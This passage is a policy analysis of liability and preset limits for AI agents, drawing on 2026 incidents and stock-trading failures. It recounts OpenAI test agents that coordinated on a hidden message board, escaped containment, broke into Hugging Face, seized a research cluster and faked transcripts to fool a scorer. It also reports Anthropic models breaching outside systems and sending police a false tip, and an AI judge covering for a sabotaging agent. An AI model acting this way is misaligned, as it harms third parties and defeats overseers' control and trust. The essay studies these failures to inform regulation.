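Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this idea to cars. When a government-authorised self-driving car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") is immune from prosecution for how it drives. A company, typically the manufacturer, answers to regulators instead as the "authorised self-driving entity". The user remains responsible for things a person still controls, such as insurance and children's seat belts. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and he fails to do so in the time allowed.

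The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. Its immunity covers only cars that can drive safely without anyone watching the road, and both of theirs needed a human to watch. The Act leaves open how to share blame for cars like those. It mainly stops a company from advertising a car as self-driving and then expecting its owner to answer for the driving. A similar rule for AI agents would require a company either to run an agent unsupervised and accept the consequences, or to give its supervisor real control.

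The European Union's AI Act sets out what real control involves for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers will have to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their decisions and stop them. Companies that use the systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover information, skill and authority well but are much less specific about time. A stop button at PocketOS would have technically met the requirement without helping Crane, and his coding agent probably would not have counted as high-risk anyway.

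Companies could also satisfy such rules on paper by appointing an overseer who signs everything. To prevent this, a court or regulator could let a company shift blame to a supervisor only if the company proves that she had all four elements of control. The freight company would need records showing that its alerts were clear, that she had enough time to read them, and that she could stop the agent without asking anyone. Without them, it would owe the full $10m, enough to make the basic safeguards worth buying.

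The company might respond by getting rid of its supervisors. The ports would be no worse off if the supervisors could not have lowered the risk. But if they could have, accidents would become more frequent and the company would pay for them, so it would have a reason to keep the supervisors and give them the time and authority to do their job.

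## What happened to the firms whose agents broke into other systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Yet OpenAI should be easier to deter than the freight company, because courts and regulators can easily find it, it could pay for a $10m accident many times over, and it employs people to notice when its agents misbehave. Anthropic's agents also broke into other organisations' systems. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether a firm with a lot to lose restrains its agents.

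### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, each agent has to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail.

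Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that the intended method cannot work on 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR estimates that roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

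By then most of the agents had already worked out their flags by cheating. They kept going because a published paper about the test had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This is the closest the incident comes to a test of deterring the agents themselves, and the result is discouraging. Hundreds of agents responded to an expected penalty by looking for ways to fool whoever imposed it, including faking parts of their own transcripts. METR found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. A few agents refused to take part, but in the refusals OpenAI quotes, they cited ethics and scope, not the risk of disqualification.

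Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Dubach, a technology blogger, writes that the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July and that their access ended on 13 July. By then the agents had copied four private code repositories and opened five customer datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, made the attack public and mentioned a report to law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agents had broken in.

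OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged strange activity inside OpenAI, where agents had taken control of a research cluster. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, having realised it was responsible a week after Hugging Face stopped the attack.

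### The decisions people made

OpenAI's technical report blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". It also describes several occasions when somebody could have prevented the attack.

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed a shared service, and investigators found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI paused its hacking tests, repaired the service and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

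Whoever gave the advice on 27 June may not be to blame. That person had several days and at least some of the relevant information, but may not have had the authority to halt the run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. It also admits that the leaders handling the July response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages. Alarming information seems never to have reached the chief executive.

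OpenAI made other decisions before the tests, when nobody was in a hurry. It has monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had a good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking requests, because it wanted to find out how well the models could hack. That reason does not apply to the monitors, which can raise an alarm without changing what an agent can do.

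METR adds that the number of agents mattered. OpenAI launched tens of thousands at once and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days, so the agents that found one another could organise large projects. OpenAI could have launched fewer agents or set them to stop automatically when stuck on impossible tasks. Penalties are supposed to encourage inexpensive preset limits like these.

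Most of what is known about these human decisions comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators spent six days at the company and took no fee, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR also writes that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting choices, although it stands by its conclusions.

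### Incidents at other firms, and other incidents at OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had breached the live systems of three organisations during security tests. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems ran it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*. In October, Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that Anthropic's models had tried to get into government websites and that one had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

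OpenAI's agents also reached Australian government websites, where California alleges they accessed non-public data in June. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is probably about the same incident. It describes the target as a healthcare database and cites press coverage from 23 September. If the incidents are the same, the public learned of it about three months after it happened.

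IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents during testing, after making only 27 public. Not all of these were successful attacks, and OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri says most were minor, according to 韓's report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, *OpenAI被指隱瞞80宗事故 遭加州控告漠視公眾安全*.

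Even so, the gap shows the limits of reputation as a restraint, because customers and journalists can react only to incidents they hear about. The larger number came out only through a state investigation. Unfortunately, it then became an exhibit in a lawsuit, and other developers will have noticed that prosecutors may use a firm's records of its agents' escapes against it. Arlen and Kraakman describe this problem with policing measures: liability can discourage firms from monitoring themselves. Their solution, lower penalties for firms that monitor and report, would fit here too.

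### Investigations and lawsuits

Most of the formal consequences arrived in the autumn.

| Who acted | Against | Over | Demand | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | OpenAI, Anthropic | Safety incidents, safeguards and marketing | Documents, with testimony from executives reportedly to follow | Subpoenas sent 14 October |
| Eight states | OpenAI | ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users | Varies by state | Separate suits filed 14 October |
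| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX companies | Loss of control over agents | A court order to change their practices | Complaint dated 12 November |
| California | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack and other agent incidents | A court order, profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant | Filed 16 November |
| Oregon | OpenAI | ChatGPT's effects on children | At least $2.035bn, plus civil penalties | Filed 17 November |

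Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, write that the eight attorneys general each sued in their own state's courts. Florida had sued earlier, in a suit that names Sam Altman personally, so the count before California and Oregon joined is nine with Florida and eight without it. The lawyers for the four nonprofits include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which also campaigns on AI risk through the courts.

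The suits over ChatGPT have little bearing on agents. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) describes claims about suicides, flattery and weak age checks. OpenAI could settle all of them without changing how it tests a hacking model. The suits may make its executives more nervous about the courts, but not about careless testing.

California's case is the one aimed directly at the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how closely it supervised its tests. Pusateri replied that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes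 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point about the industry, since METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. But other companies' problems don't excuse OpenAI, and if the problem was so widely known, it is harder to call the attack unexpected.

No court had ruled on California's claims by mid-November, when IBTimes UK reported on the case in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

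The FTC's inquiry could matter more in the long run because it covers two developers. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. FTC chairman Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their security tests lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. That would cover Hugging Face, although the FTC still has to show that the harm falls under consumer protection law.

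The victim's chief executive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement. American hacking law requires intent, so the lack of intent Delangue described is also the main obstacle to a prosecution.

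### The size of the penalties

These sums are demands, and a court may award much less or nothing. They can be compared only roughly with OpenAI's revenue, which a headline linked from the HK01 report puts at $10bn for the third quarter of 2026. That figure is unconfirmed, but if it is right, OpenAI takes in about $109m a day.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two named defendants, or $5,000 per violation combined. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation.

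| What counts as a violation | Number | Total | Time OpenAI needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $0.4m | 5 minutes |
| Each recorded action in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88m | 19 hours |
| Each user misled about safety, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5bn | 46 days |

The smallest total is about the value of the free computing credits METR's investigators used to read the transcripts, while the largest would worry any company. A firm deciding in June whether to monitor its tests could not have known which total would apply, and would have had to discount each one by the chance that nobody would trace the attack or that the state would lose its case. California also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, but any profit from testing a model that was never released is hard to measure.

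The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. If OpenAI's revenue is $40bn a year, four times the unconfirmed quarterly figure, its maximum fine would be $1.2bn, or 11 days' revenue. Oregon's demand is larger, at 19 days' revenue, but it concerns a chatbot rather than an agent that broke into other systems.

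Court orders may be a stronger threat than any of these sums. OpenAI says its security work after July delayed its frontier research at significant cost. An order that imposed similar delays for a year, while competitors carried on, could hurt OpenAI far more than paying $88m. A judge could also require the company to monitor every test, rather than leave it to decide whether monitoring was cheaper than being sued.

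### What made OpenAI stop

OpenAI took its most drastic steps long before the subpoenas and lawsuits.

| 2026 | OpenAI | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff advise against stopping the test run | |
| 5–7 July | Pauses its hacking tests, then restarts them | |
| 13–16 July | | Hugging Face cuts off the agents, reports the attack to law enforcement and tells the public |
| 20–25 July | Stops ExploitGym, then all training and use of the research model | |
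| Summer | | The FTC opens an investigation |
| By 26 August | Pauses one type of training for models it plans to release, and publishes its reports | |
| 20 September | Another agent escapes during a training run, California alleges | |
| 14 October | | FTC subpoenas; eight states sue over ChatGPT |
| 12–17 November | | Four nonprofits, California and Oregon sue |

The late July shutdowns came almost three months before the subpoenas and nearly four months before California's suit, so OpenAI cannot have been reacting to either, but it may have been trying to avoid future lawsuits. Outside lawyers were involved in the response, and the security company CrowdStrike was working for those lawyers. The FTC investigation also began over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, perhaps before the August pause.

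A simpler explanation for the July shutdowns is that OpenAI was protecting its own systems. By 19 July the agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters and had reached the passwords and keys for its cloud services. Any company would switch off software that was doing this to it, whatever the law said.

The August pause is harder to explain this way, because it delayed models that OpenAI intended to sell, and the immediate danger had passed. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards partly because of the attack and partly because Astra, its next model, might be capable of much more serious hacking. This explanation may well be true, but it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, because a company that expected regulators to read it would write much the same thing.

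OpenAI was probably open in large part because it was concerned for its reputation. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed anonymous. It admitted its role within a day or so of making the connection, invited METR in and published a long technical report. If California is right about the 80 incidents, OpenAI was much less open about the others, although that could also be because they were minor.

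Customers seem to have had more influence on where OpenAI was careful before July than on its decision to pause afterwards. Its safeguards were strongest in the products people pay for and weakest in internal tests, where most of the risk fell on strangers. After the attack, OpenAI was able to say that its customers' data was safe. Shavell's model predicts this difference in safeguards, since customers can take their money elsewhere but strangers can only sue.

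So self-protection best explains the shutdowns, and some mixture of reputation, expected legal trouble and real concern about Astra best explains the pause that followed. For deterrence, it matters more why OpenAI did so little beforehand. American negligence law and California's consumer law applied to it all along. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the missed warnings as failures to act, and it is difficult to argue that trouble was unforeseeable after 27 June. OpenAI, a rich and traceable company, had evidence for ten days that its agents were getting out, and it still restarted the tests.

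The threat of penalties may still have made OpenAI more careful than it would otherwise have been. Comparing OpenAI with the other large American developers doesn't help much to test this, because they faced much the same laws and had incidents of their own. Counting incidents after July doesn't help much either. OpenAI now watches its agents more closely, so it should find more escapes even if fewer happen, just as judges found more invented citations once they had learned to look for them.

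The episode of 20 September is more informative than a count because it shows what happened after detection. In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for its most severe alerts that responders should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September, California alleges, an agent in a training run got out and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. The alert may not have been in the most severe category. Even so, OpenAI was by then under federal investigation and had publicly promised to react faster.

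## Whether penalties on operators restrain agents that act faster than people can intervene

If California's account of 20 September is right, people caused the two-hour delay after the alert. A penalty might shorten such delays by making supervisors more attentive, but that helps very little when the agent acts fast. A penalty can do much more if it makes the firm limit the agent before starting it.

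### Response time

The harm an agent does before someone stops it is roughly

harm = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to decide + minutes to stop) × harm per action

Suppose the freight company's agent starts overwriting a port's schedule at 60 entries a minute, and each bad entry costs the port $500. The supervisor takes 12 minutes to notice, five to rule out a false alarm, and three to cut the agent off. In those 20 minutes the agent makes 1,200 bad entries, which cost the port $600,000. If fear of losing her job makes the supervisor twice as fast, the agent still makes 600. She would have to notice, decide and act within 50 seconds to limit the agent to 50 entries. An automatic stop would enforce that limit even if she were away.

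A person supervising an agent that makes 60 entries a minute could control each action only by approving it in advance. If she spent ten seconds on each entry, the agent would slow to six entries a minute, and the company would lose most of the benefit of using it. A sensible company would therefore require approval only for a few dangerous actions, such as deletions. It has to choose those actions before the agent starts, when it still has time to consider the penalties.

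The formula assumes that every action is equally harmful, which is often wrong. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a single deletion, so a stop after 50 actions would have been useless. A token with narrower permissions or a delay would have reduced the harm the deletion could do. Limits on individual agents also add up across copies, so a hundred agents limited to 50 entries each can make 5,000 entries between them.

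### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

Stock markets had to deal with software that acts faster than people can intervene before AI companies did. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which set new rules for brokers, describes a hypothetical faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the fault for two minutes, the algorithm places 120,000 orders worth $720m.

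The Market Access Rule ended some brokers' practice of letting customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. Brokers must have controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker itself must manage these controls. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

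The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. That program had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped sending orders once it had traded enough, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program.

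When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5bn of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15bn of others, and it lost more than $460m.

Staff had several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2m limit. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Technicians then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old program there too.

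Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148m a minute, so at that rate they would have passed $2m in about a second. No supervisor could have reacted that quickly, whatever the penalty for failing to. If the losses were proportional to the positions, an automatic stop at $2m would have cut the losses from $460m to about $140,000. Knight knew how to build such a stop, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

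### A firm with everything at stake

Deterrence theory does not easily explain Knight's failure. The freight company skips safeguards because it expects to pay only one time in four, or because most of the loss falls on the ports. Knight had neither reason, since it was certain to bear its own trading losses. The SEC (2013) later imposed a $12m penalty, which it announced as the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty added less than 3% to what the accident had already cost.

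Knight misjudged the risk. When the rule came in, its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the company lost nearly $7.5m because a trading desk used test data in the live market. It fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. A firm that sees no chance of an accident expects no penalty, however large the fine.

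The legal requirement to have preset limits did not protect Knight either. Its chief executive signed the annual certificate in March 2012, believing that the firm's controls met the rule. He did not notice that, because of a drafting mistake, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Having to sign gave him no information about the disconnected limit.

The Knight case shows that a strong motive is not enough to produce good controls. Someone also has to ask how the software might fail, and then test whether the stop works. The case does not show that penalties and trading losses never lead to better controls, because Knight is famous for failing and there is no SEC order about the brokers that connected their limits properly.

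### Citigroup's 711 alerts

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58m of shares and accidentally created an order for $444bn. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, explains how part of the order got through. The trading system produced 711 alerts in a window that showed only 18 at a time. Sixty-five were "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were "soft" blocks, and the trader dismissed them without reading them all, as the system allowed.

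According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255bn of the order and let the other $189bn through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4bn. Two teams were responsible for monitoring such trades. One team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts. The other team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts. The trader spotted the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes.

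The hard blocks took effect without anyone having to react. A soft block leaves the decision to a person who may be in a hurry and has probably dismissed many similar warnings. The algorithm also helped by spreading sales over the rest of the day, although nobody had chosen it for this purpose. It had sold less than 1% of the $189bn when the trader cancelled. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped the entire order, and Citigroup's New York desk already had one.

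A human typing error caused this incident, so it is weak evidence about software that chooses its own actions but more useful evidence about penalties. The PRA fined Citigroup £33.88m and the FCA fined it £27.77m. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup fixed most of the weaknesses its own auditors had found, but not the missing block. 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member Tom Ogg advised the PRA, says this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The action came two years after the accident. A legal duty to have preset limits can therefore become another after-the-fact penalty if regulators warn firms beforehand but fine them only after something goes wrong.

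### Whether trading errors became rarer

*Is U.S. stock trading safer?*, a 2013 Reuters analysis published by Fox Business, cites figures for the years around the Market Access Rule from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. Brokers reported 84% fewer "clearly erroneous" trades in the second half of 2012 than in the first half of 2009. But exchanges had also introduced circuit breakers in 2010, which paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

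Other FINRA figures suggest that most of the improvement came before either measure. Thomas Gira of FINRA told a conference in October 2013 that clearly erroneous trades had fallen 89% since the first half of 2008 and 55% since the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes (The Trade reported his remarks). If both figures come from the same data, errors had already fallen to about 24% of their 2008 level (11% ÷ 0.45) by the flash crash, before the SEC adopted the rule. The rule may have contributed to the later fall, but FINRA's data are unpublished and several other things changed at the same time.

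Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, studied the price bands that replaced the circuit breakers from 2013. Using cancelled trades as a stand-in for errors, they found no overall reduction compared with the circuit-breaker period. Cancellations did fall in the first phase, but for shares both with and without the new bands, so the bands were probably not the cause. The study shows how easily one could credit a new safeguard with an improvement that would have happened anyway, though it is not direct evidence about the Market Access Rule.

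Error counts can also hide the failures that matter most. Gira warned that mistakes, even if less frequent, were "much more amplified", and that the challenge was to stop them quickly. A market with fewer small mistakes could still be worse off if it had one more failure like Knight Capital's.

Compliance with the SEC's rule is still patchy. FINRA says in *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 oversight report, that examiners have found firms without reasonable limits on orders, and others that set limits too loosely or relied on a supplier's controls without understanding them. The rule seems to have had benefits besides preventing accidents. Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021) found in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* that the new checks slowed orders and drove out some strategies that depended on speed, but also reduced trading costs for other investors.

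The stock-market evidence therefore supports preset limits more strongly than it supports laws requiring them. We know which orders Citigroup's hard blocks stopped, but nobody has isolated how many failures the Market Access Rule prevented.

### Speed and late detection at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were surprisingly slow for what looks like a clear case of software outrunning people. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that its figure of 17,600 covers the attackers' actions it recovered, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That is an average of 2.7 actions a minute over nearly 108 hours. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which works out at about five a minute.

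| Incident | Average pace | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | One deletion | 9 seconds |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 89,000 trades a minute | 45 minutes |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $93m of sales a minute | 15 minutes |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 2.7 recovered actions a minute | 108 hours |

At that pace, someone who cut the agents off 20 minutes after the first recorded action would have limited them to about 54 actions and kept them out of Hugging Face's live systems, which they entered two days later. Supervision failed far more because of late detection than because of the agents' speed. OpenAI had not applied its monitors to these tests and had restarted the tests after earlier warnings. A penalty could have influenced both decisions.

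The average is misleading in some ways. Hugging Face could not recover every action, and agents often work in bursts, so a person might have had no chance to veto a particular command. The attack was also a small part of what OpenAI's agents were doing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their secret board. That is about seven a minute over the week that Greenblatt (2026) describes, in addition to the ordinary test work of tens of thousands of agents. A person who knew where to look could have followed the attack, but finding it among all that activity would have required software.

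A limit on each agent might have missed the attack too. About 700 agents took part, so the recovered actions average 25 per agent. If OpenAI had set each agent to stop after 50 actions against outside systems, an agent taking the average number of actions would not have reached the limit. OpenAI would have needed a limit on all the agents together, or an automatic stop as soon as any of them reached the internet. FINRA criticises brokers for a similar mistake when they rely on separate controls without checking the total.

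### The case for relying on liability

At the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 where Ohm testified, METR's president, Chris Painter, warned that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail (paraphrased in Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He added that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers.

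These positions are compatible. A car manufacturer's fear of being sued may affect how its engineers choose and test the brakes, even though it can't help a driver whose brakes fail years later. Hawley can reasonably expect liability to affect the design of agents in the same way, even if Painter is right that nobody can follow what they do.

DeBardeleben accepts most of this, provided that liability leads to controls that apply before the agent acts. An agent that wants to change a simulation, for instance, could submit the change to a separate reviewer and test it in an isolated environment, and the system would refuse any action whose authorisation was unclear. He warns against assuming that a second AI system is an independent check. In simulated experiments by Anthropic, an AI judge declined to report a research agent that had sabotaged a training run, because the judge shared the agent's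 objection to the run.

Liability will probably work less well for agents than it has for cars, because agents can look for ways around their safeguards. A car's brakes don't do this, and neither did Knight's old program, which repeated orders until someone stopped it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet, but they got out through a weakness in a tool they were allowed to use for fetching software packages. Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An automatic stop is much less reassuring if an agent can find a route that the stop does not cover.

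Car makers also have decades of accident data, while AI developers know little about how their newest agents fail. A heavier penalty gives developers more reason to investigate, but they may investigate the wrong thing, as Knight did. At the hearing, Painter mainly asked for companies and the government to publish more about agents' capabilities, incidents and the effectiveness of safeguards. That would help with developers' lack of knowledge about failures, which is the problem penalties handle worst. Any broker can read how Knight lost $460m and check its own servers, but a developer cannot learn from an agent's escape at another company if nobody discloses it.

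### Requiring limits by law

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that witnesses at the hearing recommended both liability and compulsory safeguards. Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers when an agent commits a cyberattack, with strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted Congress to require monitoring and control mechanisms, and to give independent researchers the same access as employees during development.

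A big advantage of compulsory limits is that a regulator can penalise a missing limit before anyone is hurt. The freight company with only $3m in assets saves $20,000 by going without basic safeguards. If an inspector visited one operator in five each year, any fine above $100,000 for missing safeguards would make the company buy them, because the expected fine would exceed the saving. The company could pay a fine of that size, but it couldn't cover a $10m accident.

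When nobody can find an operator, inspection does not help, and it is better to put limits in the systems that agents use. An exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading whether or not the broker behind the orders was careful. A port's booking system could slow down any account that changes hundreds of entries in a minute, and a database host could delay every large deletion. But the host or port would have to pay for these limits, and they would annoy some legitimate users.

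Even with compulsory limits, liability still has to cover some of the harm. If complying with the safety rule were a complete defence, the freight company would run its agent too much, as it would under a negligence rule, and would have no reason to add a better safeguard the regulator had not thought of.

Regulators may also choose the wrong limit. Requiring full safeguards in the port example would cost society $0.15m more per deployment than requiring basic ones. The SEC partly avoided this problem by letting brokers choose their own thresholds, as long as the controls are "reasonably designed". But firms may choose thresholds so high that they rarely stop anything. Citigroup had a similar problem in London, where its hard limit for a single stock within a basket was $2bn before the error and $250m afterwards.

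A reasonable compromise for agents would be to require a few things that are easy to check. An operator could have to show that an agent's account reaches only the systems it needs, that its total activity across all copies is limited, and that the automatic stop works when tested. The operator would choose the numerical limits and remain liable for any harm the agent causes. It should also have to explain any limit that its staff can override with a click.

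Automatic stops can also cause problems. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if it had finished, and a stop that goes off every day will tempt staff to disable it. These problems are stronger reasons to test stops and design tasks that an agent can abandon safely than to rely on a supervisor, who would face the same choice with less time.

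### Harm that nobody can reverse or pay for

Markets can sometimes undo a mistake. After the flash crash, exchanges and FINRA cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those shortly before. In May 2013, shares in the oil company Anadarko fell from $90 to one cent in the last minute of trading, when the circuit breakers did not apply, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades below $87.56. An action that can be reversed does less harm, so people have more time to respond to it.

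A death or the release of stolen data cannot be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a trade. If the harm is also far larger than the operator's assets, the prospect of a penalty has almost no influence on how carefully the operator limits the agent. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $1,000 per action. An operator with $3 million to lose faces an expected penalty of only 0.3 cents per action, even if courts always find it liable.

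A stop after 50 actions would still leave $50,000 of expected harm in this example. It would be better to limit the agent's access to whatever could cause the catastrophe than to limit its speed. A government could require this in advance and fine operators that fail to do it, at a level they can pay. But someone would have to verify that the limit holds against an agent that may look for a way around it, and Axios reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee this for their own testing environments. Where nobody can verify it, the safer rule is to prohibit running the agent with that access and penalise any firm that does, whether or not anything goes wrong.
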